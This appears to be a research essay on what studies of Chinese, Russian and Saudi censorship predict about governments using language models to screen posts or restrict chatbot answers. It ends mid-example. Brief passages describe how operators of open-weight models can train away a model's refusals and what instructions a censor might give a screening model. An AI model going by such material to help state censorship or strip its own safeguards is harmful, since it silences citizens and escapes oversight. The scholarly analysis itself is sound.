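# What research on censorship predicts about language models used for political control

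## Censorship, delegation and the two uses of a language model

Censorship is the restriction of expression or information by a government or by others it compels to act. On the internet, private companies do much of this work, deleting posts and blocking search terms because the law requires them to. Political scientists have measured this work closely since the early 2010s, above all in China. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do part of it by judging whether a post breaks a rule. They also answer questions that people once put to a search engine, which gives governments a reason to restrict the models' output. Findings about human censors and simpler software can help predict how governments will use language models and where the models will fall short of what governments want.

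### Who compels the removal

Every large platform removes material, and most removals have nothing to do with a government. A company might, for instance, delete advertisements for a rival platform. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Spotify, describes content moderation as the systematic monitoring and regulation of what users post. In *Service-Level Censorship*, Jessica Batke, an editor at the magazine ChinaFile, and the computer scientist Laura Edelson propose counting a company's removal as censorship if a government asked for it, formally or informally, and the company faces real consequences for declining. The difference matters to users because they can avoid a platform's rules by switching platforms, but may have to leave the country to avoid a censorship law.

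Under these tests, removing content counts as government censorship if a government compels it, whatever the purpose. That includes an American platform taking down child sexual abuse material under federal law. Batke and Edelson accept this, since platforms everywhere enforce local law, and they distinguish China by the length and vagueness of its list of prohibited content. Cases must therefore also be distinguished by purpose. The concern here is political control, where a government restricts speech to protect its own hold on power.

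Some researchers define censorship more broadly. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025), a survey of internet controls, includes private parties who suppress content merely because they find it objectionable. That definition covers more of what people complain about online, but it blurs the distinction between a firm acting under threat of closure and a firm trying to keep its customers. Any prediction depends on that distinction because the two firms will make different mistakes.

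### Fear, friction and flooding

In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Margaret Roberts (2017), a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, divides the Chinese government's censorship methods into three types. The first, which she calls fear, uses punishment or the threat of it to make people censor themselves. Courts have sent journalists and activists to prison for what they wrote. The laws are broad enough to apply to almost anyone, but in practice the authorities target people with an audience.

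Friction is control that makes information harder, but not impossible, to reach. The standard example is the Great Firewall, the system that blocks selected foreign websites in China. People can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), but this takes some money and effort. Deleting posts about an event also creates friction, since a determined reader can usually still find out about it.

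Flooding buries unwelcome news under other material. Roberts and two co-authors estimated that government workers posting under false names wrote about 448 million distracting, pro-government posts a year, concentrated around crises. Roberts counts flooding as censorship because it, too, makes good information harder to find, though this stretches the word, since nothing is removed.

Friction accounts for most of censorship's effect on ordinary people, and Roberts's evidence suggests why a government would prefer it. Only 3 to 5 percent of urban residents reported using a VPN. Most non-users who knew the firewall could be bypassed said they had no reason to do it, did not know how or found it too bothersome; very few mentioned fear. Twitter data also suggested that few people bypassed the firewall. About as many regular users said they were in mainland China as in Hong Kong, where the site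 was open and the online population was roughly a hundredth the size. The survey figures are old, and all of this evidence comes from China, so it gives stronger support to a claim about how friction can work than to a claim about every censoring state.

Friction also appeals to governments because it is hard to notice. Only half of the internet users in one urban survey knew that the Firewall existed, and people who lose a post may blame a technical fault. Those who do recognise censorship tend to get angry. In Roberts's experiments, participants who ran into it became less supportive of government censorship. Sudden, obvious blocks can also teach people to evade them. When the authorities cut off Instagram during protests in Hong Kong, mainland users downloaded VPNs (millions of them, Roberts and William Hobbs believe) and used them to reach Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia. Roberts says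 in Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored* that heavy repression also cuts a government off from knowledge of its own population, while friction lets some of that knowledge through.

### How the state delegates

Almost none of this requires officials to read posts. Under delegated censorship, private companies do the censoring and the state holds them liable for what they leave up. For *Delegated Censorship*, Sun and Zhao ran an online political publication, tested which versions of its articles survived censorship, and interviewed officials. They found that the state hands much of the responsibility to internet companies and varies its scrutiny with timing and target.

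China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies to censor their users. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, translates the text in force since January 2026. Article 13 sets broad prohibitions. Nobody may use a network to endanger the nation's "security, reputation, or interests", incite subversion or spread false information that disrupts economic or social order. Under Article 49, companies that discover prohibited material among their users' posts must stop its transmission, delete it, keep a record and report it. Article 69 sets fines for failing to do so, from RMB 50,000 to RMB 10 million (about $1.4 million) where the consequences are exceptionally severe, with up to RMB 1 million for the individuals responsible. Regulators can also close the service or revoke its licence. *China Finalises Amendments to the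 Cybersecurity Law* (2025), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists heavier sanctions for failing to control illegal content among the main changes in the 2025 amendments.

Companies usually write the rules that turn broad prohibitions into decisions about which posts to delete. Officials do send some specific orders, as in August 2023, when they told platforms to remove everything about a band called Slap, including its lyrics and merchandise. But companies mostly compile their own lists of forbidden terms, and studies keep finding that the lists differ from firm to firm. Batke and Edelson suggest a reason for this arrangement. If the government issued a master list, platforms would have an excuse for leaving up anything it omitted. A company that has to guess what is forbidden will tend to censor more than it needs to.

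The penalties push in the same direction. Article 69 punishes leaving forbidden material up but sets no fine for deleting too much. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) draw the standard inference from legal scholarship that one-sided liability should lead to over-removal, where more speech is removed than the censor's own aims require.

Companies also have a commercial reason to remove less, because lively posts keep users on a platform. Batke and Edelson cite the social scientist Blake Miller, who studied censored posts and internal chat logs from the microblogging site Weibo and found that platforms disobey directives when obeying would reduce engagement. The Chinese government evidently suspects this. In 2020 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, commissioned an automated system that would plant illicit posts on commercial platforms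 and time the response. Over-removal is therefore a reasonable expectation under delegation, but its extent depends on how closely the state checks and how much traffic the company stands to lose.

### Keyword lists, classifiers and instructed models

Suppose a platform must remove calls to gather in a city's main square on Sunday. The oldest automatic method is a keyword list. An employee enters "square" and "Sunday", and the software catches every post that contains both. Such combinations are common; a censor at a Chinese search engine said in an interview that "concentration camp" became sensitive only alongside "Xinjiang". The list will also catch a notice about the Sunday farmers' market in the square. This is a false positive, a harmless item that a filter wrongly flags. The list will miss calls to gather that don't contain both keywords, such as "see you all by the fountain after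 lunch".

To train a classifier, staff label thousands of posts as permitted or forbidden, and the classifier's internal numbers are adjusted until its labels match theirs. It can then recognise phrasings that nobody listed. But such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), and has to infer it from the labelled examples. If a new subject is forbidden next month, such as a factory strike, staff may have to collect new examples and train the classifier again.

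An instruction-following model is a language model that carries out a task described in ordinary words, without being trained for that task. The platform gives the model its written rule about gatherings along with each post, and the model gives a verdict and, if asked, its reasoning. An employee can extend the rule to cover the strike by adding a sentence. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) say the method's main appeal is that instructions are so easy to revise, but they note that drafting and testing a good one still takes time.

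The method has known weaknesses. Verdicts can shift with trivial features of the instruction. Palla and colleagues mention the use of bullet points instead of paragraphs, and *Case as Judge* (2026) notes that small changes in a policy's wording can flip the decision on the same post. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model built to apply any written policy it is given, in October 2025, the company acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still outperform it, and that running it on everything a platform carries would be slow and expensive. The point about cost will probably become outdated first. These sources all discuss ordinary moderation, where inconsistent verdicts are a serious fault. A company that is penalized only for the banned posts it misses may mind inconsistency less, provided the model errs toward deletion.

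### Operators, open weights and safeguards

The operator of a model is the company, agency or person who deploys it and sets its instructions, and may not be the developer who trained it. Neumann and colleagues describe a "prompt stack" in which the developer's instructions take priority over those of the business deploying the model, which take priority over those of the person typing. If a censor rents a model over the internet, the developer's instructions therefore override the censor's, and the developer can also monitor the traffic and close the account.

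Open-weight models change that position because their developers publish the parameters, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter a copy. The licence for the gpt-oss-safeguard models, for example, lets anyone use, modify and deploy them freely. An operator with a private copy answers to no provider above it. Any remaining resistance has to come from the model's training, and the operator can try to remove it by training the model further.

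A safeguard is a measure meant to stop misuse. Some safeguards are built into the model, chiefly through training it to refuse certain requests. Others sit outside the model, as filters on its inputs and outputs, monitoring and account bans. A model refuses when it states explicitly that it will not do what was asked, and deflects when it withholds the help without saying so. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. Asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall and replied that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". The same training can teach a model to refuse a request for a bomb recipe or to avoid a dissident's name, so the technique alone does not show whether a restriction is a safeguard or censorship.

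### Screening other people's speech, and restricting a chatbot's own

A government can have a model screen what other people write, such as posts on a platform or messages in a group chat. The model labels the text, and a person or another program acts on the label. That action usually creates friction, such as by removing a post, but it can also contribute to fear, because Chinese platforms report influential users to the authorities.

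The government can instead require that a chatbot's own answers stay within bounds. China has done this by extending its delegation of censorship to a new kind of company. Pan and Xu recount that rules issued in 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and require those that could sway public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment before release. Regulators recorded 238 services completing the filing process in 2024, and violations fall under the Cybersecurity Law, among others. Companies comply by shaping the model in training and by running a separate live filter, which checks questions and answers for sensitive words and cuts the conversation off when it finds them. The live filter is also a kind of screener, but it restricts what the chatbot service will discuss. Users again face friction. Pan and Xu count even false answers as a sign of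 censorship because they make the truth harder to obtain. One model, for example, described the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons.

A chatbot's refusals are an unreliable guide to how the same model would censor posts. Liu and colleagues tested ten models from the United States, China and the open-weight community, varying several features of the requests, including their collective-action potential. This is the degree to which a message could help people organise or act together, whatever its opinion of the government. Earlier research had found that Chinese censors target this potential more than criticism as such. The Chinese chatbots also refused organising requests more often, but they refused some plain criticism too, even though the models could distinguish the two. Refusal rates therefore reflect the developer's policy, and a different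 operator could instruct the same model to delete calls to gather and leave criticism up. Similarly, a model that talks freely about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre presumably has enough information about it to be good at finding posts that allude to it.

The two uses also meet resistance from different sources. With a restricted chatbot, users try to get around restrictions that the company wants to keep in place. With a screener, the operator wants the model to comply, and the obstacle is the model's safeguards, if it has any. A model whose restrictions are easily bypassed by clever phrasing makes a poor censored chatbot, but it may suit an agency that wants posts sorted without refusals.

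Refusals are also harder to measure than deleted posts, which researchers can find and count, because only the person who asked sees a refusal. A model can refuse any phrasing of any request, including everyday tasks such as drafting or translating, which platform moderation never touched. Restrictions trained into a model's weights remain when someone copies the model, but a live filter applies only to the provider's own service, which is one reason the same Chinese chatbot gives less censored answers on a foreign server. A model used for screening follows a rule in the operator's instructions, and the next operator can write a different one.

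## What censors remove: criticism compared with organising

Before a model can censor, someone has to put into words what the state wants removed. In the early 2010s, Chinese censors left much harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts about protests, including posts that took the government's side. Researchers still disagree about how much criticism the censors tolerated.

### Posts collected before the censors reached them

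*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) started the debate by comparing two theories of what censors remove. Under the state critique theory, censors remove posts that criticise the state, its policies or its leaders, so that what remains is more favourable to those in power. Under the theory of collective action potential, they remove posts about people acting together outside government control, whether or not those posts criticise the government. Earlier writers had tended not to distinguish the two theories, and an angry post about a protest fits both. To separate them, the researchers needed posts that praised the government during a protest and posts that attacked it when nobody was protesting, including those that censors had deleted.

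Staff at Chinese websites read posts by hand and made most of their deletions within 24 hours. The researchers' software downloaded posts from 1,382 of these sites sooner than that, then checked later whether each post was still there. For the first half of 2011 they collected 3,674,698 posts in 85 topic areas, ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular online game, and drew a random sample of 127,283 for closer analysis. Censors removed about 13 percent of posts overall. The researchers had graded each topic's political sensitivity in advance, but the grades explained little about which posts were removed. Censors removed 24 percent of posts on the most sensitive topics, against 16 and 17 percent on the other two levels.

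Events explained much more. Discussion of a topic usually runs along quietly and then jumps when something happens. The researchers found 87 of these jumps, which they called volume bursts, and traced each one to an event in the news. They sorted the events into five types: collective action potential, criticism of the censors, pornography, government policy and other news. Two people who did the sorting independently agreed on 86 of the 87. For each burst the researchers then calculated what they called censorship magnitude:

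censorship magnitude = percentage of posts censored during the burst − percentage censored in the same topic outside bursts

Suppose censors remove 5 percent of posts about a town in ordinary weeks and 45 percent during a riot there. The censorship magnitude is the difference, 40 percentage points. Subtracting the ordinary rate keeps researchers from mistaking constant heavy censorship of a topic for a reaction to one event.

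Censorship magnitude averaged 27 points for events with collective action potential, −1 for policy events and −4 for other news. So censors, if anything, deleted a slightly smaller share of posts than usual during a surge of discussion about a new policy. The most heavily censored events included protests in Inner Mongolia after a coal truck killed a herder, and riots by migrant workers in the southern town of Zengcheng. They also included a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province, after a rumour that its iodine protected people against radiation from the Fukushima nuclear accident. That rumour had nothing to do with the Chinese government. On one local website, censors removed every post supporting an environmental campaigner whom the central government backed, probably because he had a record of organising people.

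The researchers next compared critical and supportive posts on the same subjects. Censors removed about 80 percent of both kinds of post about Ai Weiwei's arrest, the Inner Mongolia protests and a bombing in Fuzhou over demolished housing. They removed about 10 percent of both kinds about the one-child policy, corruption policy and rising food prices. Censors left up a post that accused the government of Yulin, a city in Shaanxi province, of shameless greed and contempt for life, but removed one that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised official compensation for people who had lost their homes. Pornography and criticism of the censors were exceptions to the pattern. Censors removed both heavily all the time, though people could attack almost any policy other than censorship.

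These results depend on a broad definition. An event counted as having collective action potential if it involved protest or crowds offline, if it concerned people who had organised or incited such action before, or if it touched on a kind of nationalism that had led to protest before. Ai Weiwei's arrest meets the second criterion even if nobody was planning to gather. We would expect the same deletions if the censors were protecting the Communist Party from its best-known critics.

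The researchers also proposed that censors judge events rather than individual posts. Two censors would often disagree about whether a post might help start a protest, but they could fairly easily agree on whether it was about the Zengcheng riots. Identifying those posts still required human readers, because a search for "Zengcheng" also returns posts about the local lychee harvest.

### What randomisation added

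The 2013 collection included only published posts, but many Chinese sites review some submissions before publishing them. If the sites stopped most criticism at that stage, the censors would look more tolerant than they were. Critical posts might also differ from supportive ones in wording, or come from different kinds of accounts, and those differences could affect the censors' decisions.

King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, dealt with both problems by submitting their own posts. They opened two accounts on each of 100 sites, including the three leading microblogs and 97 of the top blogging sites. Between April and July 2013, their assistants wrote 1,200 posts about current events, some with collective action potential and some without, and took the government's side in half of them. The same people wrote all the types of post, each post was 100 to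 200 characters long, and the posts being compared contained the same keywords. The researchers randomly assigned the posts to accounts. Because authors, accounts and vocabulary were balanced, any consistent difference in how the posts were treated had to result from their topic or the side they took.

Of the 100 sites, 66 used automated review before publication. It caught 40 percent of all submissions, and 63 percent of those never appeared. The results still matched the 2013 pattern. Censors removed posts about collective-action events at rates roughly 20 to 40 percentage points higher than posts about other events. Whether a post supported or opposed the government made no detectable difference in eleven of the twelve topics tested. Automated review contributed almost nothing to this pattern, which came from people reading the posts afterwards.

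The censors treated posts about two other events about the same as posts on ordinary news. One was the annual protest march in Hong Kong. The other was an online campaign against a school principal who had taken six girls to a hotel, in which people posted photographs of themselves with a protest sign. The censors seem to have worried about crowds in the streets of mainland China, and much less about crowds elsewhere or protests online.

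There is less evidence about criticism of China's top leader. To study it, King and colleagues went back to collecting other people's posts. On 28 December 2013 President Xi Jinping queued for steamed buns at an ordinary Beijing restaurant, which set off a wide discussion of corruption, house prices and the absence of elections. Among 82,280 posts, censors removed 18 percent of those critical of Xi and 14 percent of those supporting him, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers concluded that people could write vitriolic posts about even the top leaders "without fear of censorship".

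Posts about a single lunch are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Censors also removed 21 percent of the posts that merely described the visit. In three other bursts without collective action potential, which touched on Tibet, Xinjiang and Ai Weiwei, they removed only 6 to 12 percent. They may have handled any discussion of Xi with extra care, whether supportive or critical. Comparing critical with supportive posts would not detect this.

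Randomisation also had a limit, because the experiment could randomly assign posts to accounts but not choose at random which events were protests. The four collective-action events it covered differed from the ordinary news in more ways than the presence of a crowd.

### Invited criticism and challenges to the Party

The Chinese government sometimes runs consultation campaigns that invite public comments, including criticism, on proposed policies. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, pointed out that a significant share of the posts in the 2013 study coincided with such campaigns. If officials requested complaints about a draft policy, the survival of those complaints shows only that officials wanted to read them. Censors might remove unrequested complaints more often, but the 2013 study counted both kinds together. Gueorguiev and Malesky reanalysed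 the study's aggregate data, examined censorship directives, and concluded that the evidence supports "a more conservative version" of the original thesis.

Consultation cannot explain all of the surviving criticism. Critical posts fared about as well as supportive ones on Xi's lunch and on a gang-rape case involving the son of a well-known army performer, one of the topics in the 2014 experiment. Nobody had invited public comment on either subject. But these are isolated cases, and the objection is strongest for debates about government policy, which supplied much of the evidence that censors tolerate criticism.

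Another objection is that "criticism" covers two different things. *The Dilemma of Criticism* (Shao 2018) separates challenges to the Party's right to rule from complaints that the government is doing its job badly. A government can answer complaints about its performance by improving services or punishing an official, and deleting them makes it look as though it can only cover up its failures. It can't answer a demand for a multi-party system in the same way.

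Shao argues that the 2014 experiment could not separate the effect of such challenges from that of collective action, because real events involve both. A Tibetan woman's self-immolation, a clash in Xinjiang and an album by Ai Weiwei about his imprisonment all involved collective action as the researchers defined it, and all three also defied the Party on ethnic policy or democracy. The fourth event, by contrast, was a dispute with local officials, in which villagers in Panxu, Fujian province, smashed police cars over farmland taken for a golf course.

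To separate the two, Shao wrote 22 imaginary news stories, each in two or four nearly identical versions. One story described a corruption scandal involving either a provincial department director or a central government minister, depending on the version. Fifty-nine Chinese journalists and editors, who receive censorship instructions in their work, each read one version of every story. They rated its sensitivity from 1 (anyone may report it freely) to 7 (even the official news agency tries to stay silent, and no related blog post survives).

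A strong challenge to the Party raised the rating by 1.26 points, nearly as much as the 1.50 points from collective action potential. Complaints about poor performance had no effect on their own, but they raised the rating by about another 0.8 points when the story also challenged the Party. Stories with a strong political challenge and little collective action potential averaged 4.36, compared with 3.54 for stories with high collective action potential and little political challenge. These averages are not adjusted for other differences between the stories, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that criticism makes no difference.

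Shao's data are also ratings, not records of deletions. The respondents were volunteers recruited by email and social media, and most worked for commercial news outlets. A newspaper carries more authority than an unknown blogger, so censors may well hold it to a stricter standard. King and his co-authors have a good reply in the Panxu protest, where censors removed posts at a higher rate although the dispute posed little challenge to Party rule. Shao's experiment confirms that collective action matters and adds a second factor that matters nearly as much, at least in the news media. It also helps explain cases that the original theory explains poorly. For example, censors quickly removed a story about a primary-school pupil who wrote to Xi with advice about his weight, although the child was not organising anybody and the letter was not hostile.

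### Leaked orders and company logs

Orders to censors are more direct evidence of what officials want than the deletions that follow. Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, analysed 1,403 secret directives from March 2007 to April 2013. China Digital Times, an independent news organisation, had published the directives, many of which discontented journalists had leaked. About 57 percent banned a story outright. The others told the media to follow the official account, limit coverage of a story, or promote it.

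Tai scored each directive from 0 for a ban to 3 for encouragement and averaged the scores by subject. Protests and religion had the lowest average, 0.30, so officials banned them most consistently. Stories about individuals, most of them critics of the regime in some respect, came next at 0.45. Political reform scored 0.55, while Party activities, which the media were often told to promote, scored 1.83. King and his co-authors would expect protest to rank first, but officials banned stories about prominent critics almost as consistently.

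The number of directives gives a different ranking. Officials were the most common subject, at 13.6 percent of directives, while protests made up 4.9 percent. Tai suggests that protests occur less often than accidents or scandals and need only a simple ban, whereas careful management of other stories can win the Party support. Local authorities banned stories in 64 percent of their directives, compared with 55 percent for central authorities, and devoted a larger share to stories about officials. A provincial leader who wants promotion has reason to hide a local scandal that the central government would like to know about. A province might therefore give a censorship model different instructions than Beijing would.

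The collection is not a random sample. Journalists may be more likely to leak orders they find unreasonable, and local orders are probably under-represented. Most of the directives went to news organisations, so they are weaker evidence of what an ordinary user could post.

According to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *The business of censorship* (2016), a former Weibo employee collected the company's censorship logs so that people could study them. Each document contains the orders for a ten-hour day shift or a fourteen-hour night shift. Weibo's parent company declined to verify the logs.

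In some entries, managers drew finer distinctions than the theory of collective action potential requires. When taxi drivers in Hangzhou went on strike in August 2012, managers let the news circulate but told staff to hide posts that incited people or appealed to other cities, and to report the original author. The theory predicts that censors would remove every post about it, rather than separate news from attempts to spread the strike.

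Other entries do not involve crowds. In March 2012 a rumour spread that the television presenter Yang Lan, a celebrity with strong political connections, had become an American citizen. Managers told staff to delete the claim when small accounts made it and to report large accounts to their superiors. The following month, during the fall of the senior politician Bo Xilai, staff had to count the posts supporting and ridiculing him and note whether any influential users backed him. Both sets of orders concerned the reputation or loyalty of the elite and singled out people with large followings.

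The logs also make surviving posts weaker evidence of what the state permits, because platforms sometimes ignore government orders for fear of losing users. In *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, Miller (2018) estimated that Weibo disobeyed 16 percent of the government's directives and attributed this mainly to a fear of censoring more strictly than its competitor Tencent. But Weibo obeyed most directives, and a wish for traffic does not explain why websites removed posts that praised the government during a protest. Qin, Stromberg and Wu also attribute at least some of the openness to the state, which in their view weighs threats to its stability against the value of information from the public.

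The strongest form of the 2013 thesis, that criticism has no bearing on what censors remove, has not held up. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova 2026), a review of the field, reports that later studies inside and outside China find regimes censoring criticism and challenges to their political primacy even when nobody is organising. A narrower claim has held up well, namely that posts connected with collective action face a much higher risk of removal whichever side they take, while many complaints about policy and public services remain online. The experiment and the journalists' ratings support both parts of this claim, and the directives fit the first. This evidence all dates from 2015 or earlier, before the Cybersecurity Law took effect, so censors may tolerate a narrower range of complaints today.

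### Russia and Saudi Arabia

China can rely on deletion because its large platforms are domestic companies that the state can punish. Other governments have had less control over the platforms their citizens use, and have depended more on courts and prisons.

In Saudi Arabia much of the political argument took place on Twitter, an American platform. In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (2020), Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel studied the effects of imprisoning well-known Saudis for what they had said online, using more than 300 million tweets and Google search data from 2010 to 2017. The former prisoners mostly stopped dissenting online, but their followers became more likely to criticise the ruling family and call for a change of regime. The study is only indirect evidence about targets, because it did not measure how the authorities chose whom to arrest. Still, the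 prisoners were activists, clerics and journalists with large audiences, and the state imprisoned them, whereas a Chinese platform might have removed their posts.

Talgatova describes a study by Beazer and colleagues of how private media firms in Russia handled political advertisements. The firms disproportionately removed advertisements with anti-regime messages or calls to mobilise, even without explicit orders from the state, so criticism alone was enough to put an advertisement at risk. Russian criminal law is similarly broad. Since March 2022, spreading "false information" about the armed forces has carried a prison sentence of up to 15 years in the gravest cases, and prosecutors do not have to show that anyone was planning a protest.

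The fear of organising therefore appears outside China too, but tolerance of ordinary criticism is less evident there. Part of the difference may come from the method of control. Censors can easily delete thousands of obscure posts about a riot, whereas a trial takes time and works partly as a warning, so a government has reason to pick defendants whom others will notice. The evidence is also weaker. Neither study follows ordinary posts from publication to deletion in the way King and his co-authors did, so neither can show how much criticism the authorities in Russia or Saudi Arabia ignored.

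### What a state would tell a model to look for

Research on Chinese censorship suggests that a government using an instruction-following model to censor will direct it mainly at organising, challenges to the regime's right to rule and criticism of certain leaders, rather than at all dissent. A Chinese platform might instruct the model to remove mockery of Xi and anything that could spread a current protest, including posts that condemn the protesters. The same instructions would allow a furious complaint about hospital fees.

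Weibo's order about the taxi strike allowed the news but not appeals to other cities. A censor could give a language model almost the same instruction. The prediction concerns what the censor asks for and does not cover whether the model would apply the instruction accurately.

The prediction has to be looser for Russia and Saudi Arabia. The instructions there would probably cover more of the plain opposition to the rulers. The output might be a list of authors for the police to investigate, whereas a Chinese platform would mostly want a list of posts to hide.

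The part of the prediction about leaders has to specify whom it covers, or any deleted complaint could count as protecting somebody. For China, Shao's experiment classes provincial and central leaders, the army and Party committees as close to the core of the regime, and city officials and those below them as further away. If the prediction is right, censors should leave up most angry posts about a city's transport department.

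Repeating the 2014 experiment on a platform known to screen posts with a language model would test the prediction well. Researchers would write matched posts for and against the government, some about a protest and some about a routine matter such as bus fares, and randomly assign them to the accounts that submit them. The prediction would fail if the platform removed critical posts about bus fares far more often than supportive ones, by roughly the 20 to 40 percentage points that separated protests from other news in 2013. It would also fail if posts about a protest stayed up whenever they supported the government, because the platform would then be censoring by opinion.

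A general rise in deletions would not settle the question, because a company afraid of fines might remove too much, deleting praise as well as complaints about bus fares, without trying to suppress dissent. The most direct evidence would be leaked instructions. An order to remove every criticism of the government, including criticism of the local bus company, would contradict the prediction even if the model carried it out badly.

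## Why censors tolerate some criticism, and whether better filters would change that

A complaint about hospital fees can be useful to the government it attacks. It may reveal that a local hospital is overcharging, or that a reform has failed in a province whose leaders report success. A run of such complaints from one town may be a warning of unrest. Local officials have reason to hide these problems from their superiors, so a ruler who deletes complaints, or frightens people out of making them, loses information that is hard to get in other ways.

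In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) writes that rulers want to stop opponents from mobilising around shared unhappiness, but also want to know how unhappy people are. These aims are hard to reconcile, so some rulers run opinion polls that only officials may read, or set up petition systems. If they misjudge the public mood, a small incident can bring them down, as in Tunisia before the Arab Spring.

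Officials' reports are a poor substitute for public criticism, because officials' careers depend on what they report. After protests against China's Covid restrictions in late 2022, Xi Jinping told the president of the European Council that "students were frustrated". A commentary in The Diplomat (2022) took this as a sign that Xi's subordinates had never told him that protesters were demanding his resignation. He may equally have known and preferred not to mention it to a foreign visitor.

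### A limit on bad news

Peter Lorentzen, another political scientist, has explained why such a ruler might let journalists expose corrupt officials and then stop them partway. Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, treats censorship as a game played by a central government, its many local officials and the communities they run. An earlier version, *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (2009), sets out the order of play:

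1. The government decides how much bad news it will allow, what it will pay officials and how harshly it will punish an official whose community appears in a negative report.
2. Each official decides whether to take bribes if the chance arises.
3. National conditions, such as economic growth, turn out well or badly, but nobody observes them directly. Each community learns only how it is doing itself. A corrupt official makes a bad result more likely.
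4. Journalists report on communities that are doing badly until they reach the government's limit.
5. The government punishes the officials whose communities appeared in the news.
6. Each community decides whether to revolt. A revolt is more likely to succeed if more communities join.

If D is the share of communities doing badly and L is the limit, then

share reported in the news = min(D, L)

The public learns exactly how widespread discontent is unless reporting reaches the limit, in which case people know only that discontent is at least that widespread. The government knows no more than the public, because Lorentzen assumes that it knows only what the newspapers print.

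Allowing more press reporting makes corruption easier for the ruler to control, because lighter punishments are then enough to deter officials. If the press exposes few officials, the government must punish those few very harshly to deter the rest, and Lorentzen assumes that harsh punishments are disproportionately difficult to impose. Some honest officials risk being punished unfairly because their communities are doing badly for reasons other than corruption, so the government has to pay all its officials more to make up for that risk.

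The danger to the government is that each discontented community learns how many others there are. Suppose that in a hypothetical country of 100 towns, any number of discontented towns is equally likely, and people will revolt only if they expect more than 80 towns to join. The government lets newspapers report at most 55 discontented towns. If they report 30, everyone knows that the number is 30 and stays at home. If they report 55, the true number could be anything from 55 to 100, so people's average estimate is just under 80 and they stay at home even if the true number is 95. If the limit were 70, a report of 70 discontented towns would push their estimate above 80 and start a revolt.

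The ruler should therefore set the limit as high as possible without letting the moment of censorship itself provoke a revolt. A lower limit adds no safety and makes corruption harder to control. With no limit at all, the ruler would catch the most corruption but face a revolt whenever discontent really was widespread. The more he stands to lose by being overthrown, the less attractive that becomes. Comparing the payoffs in the 2009 version shows when the high limit is also better than strict censorship that leaves corruption alone:

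q × (K − g) > C

Here q is the chance that an official has an opportunity to be corrupt, K is what corruption costs the government, and g is what the official gains from it. C is the cost of deterring corruption with the help of the press. The official's gain makes press freedom less worthwhile to the government because officials who can take bribes will accept lower pay.

Lorentzen's evidence comes from the Chinese press after the early 1990s. In 2000 the newspaper *Southern Weekend* revealed that faulty blood collection, often with the collusion of local officials, had infected whole villages in Henan province with HIV. After the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, magazines asked whether corruption explained why so many schools had collapsed. The Central Propaganda Department often allowed such reporting for a time and then stopped it. The producers of one investigative programme on state television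 reportedly had a quota for negative stories, which is close to the limit in Lorentzen's game. These cases fit the theory but cannot rule out the simpler explanation that the censors were sometimes slow.

The arrangement also requires a government to stop reporting quickly at the chosen point, keep national politics out of the news altogether and resist the temptation to censor more than it had planned. Lorentzen doubts that many regimes could manage this. Local politics complicates the arrangement further. *"Supervision by Public Opinion" or by Government Officials?* (2017) likewise argues that criticism of local officials helps the central government make them comply, but adds that local leaders also use it to establish authority over their own subordinates.

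### What citizens learn about one another

In Lorentzen's game, all discontented people are on the same side. Jidong Chen and Yiqing Xu (2017), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Allow Citizens to Voice Opinions Publicly?*, consider citizens who may disagree. Suppose a city plans to restrict private cars. A driver who talks only to other drivers may assume that almost everyone is angry and would join a protest. If an open argument online showed that many residents want the restrictions, the driver would expect a smaller crowd. If the argument showed instead that nearly everyone opposed the plan, the government could see the danger and drop the plan.

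Chen and Xu conclude that a government will allow public discussion only if it expects opinion to be sufficiently divided. Their account therefore differs from Lorentzen's on which complaints a government would tolerate. Lorentzen's ruler wants to hear about a corrupt county official even if everyone in the county agrees, so long as the news stays local. For Chen and Xu, a scandal that nobody defends, such as contaminated food, is riskier for the government to let people discuss than a dispute over parking.

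Both accounts are theoretical. They show that tolerating criticism could benefit a ruler, but not that rulers tolerate it for that reason. Field experiments can at least test whether officials pay attention to what citizens write.

Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, posted requests for help getting a welfare payment on the websites of 2,103 Chinese county governments. About a third of the counties replied. Adding a vague threat of collective action to a request raised the response rate by 8 to 10 percentage points, as did adding a threat to complain to higher levels of government. Claiming to be a loyal, long-standing Party member made no difference. County leaders typically received summaries of the complaints on these websites at regular intervals, often weekly.

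Officials therefore read complaints, and they react most to those that could cause trouble with their superiors or among citizens. But the researchers counted any reply that was not automated, even a request for more details, so the experiment did not measure whether anyone received the payment. It also does not show that the government needs complaints to appear on social media, since citizens also use official petition sites. *From Internet to Social Safety Net* (Jiang, Meng and Zhang, 2019) analysed more than 900,000 petitions and found that a substantial share concerned the problems of poorer people. Many came from less developed rural and suburban areas.

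### What a precise filter would leave up

A ruler has a reason to care about a filter's mistakes because these complaints are useful. In an invented example, users write 1,000 critical posts. Twenty help people organise, and the ruler wants those removed. The other 980 only complain. A crude filter, such as a long keyword list, removes 400 posts, while a precise one removes 30.

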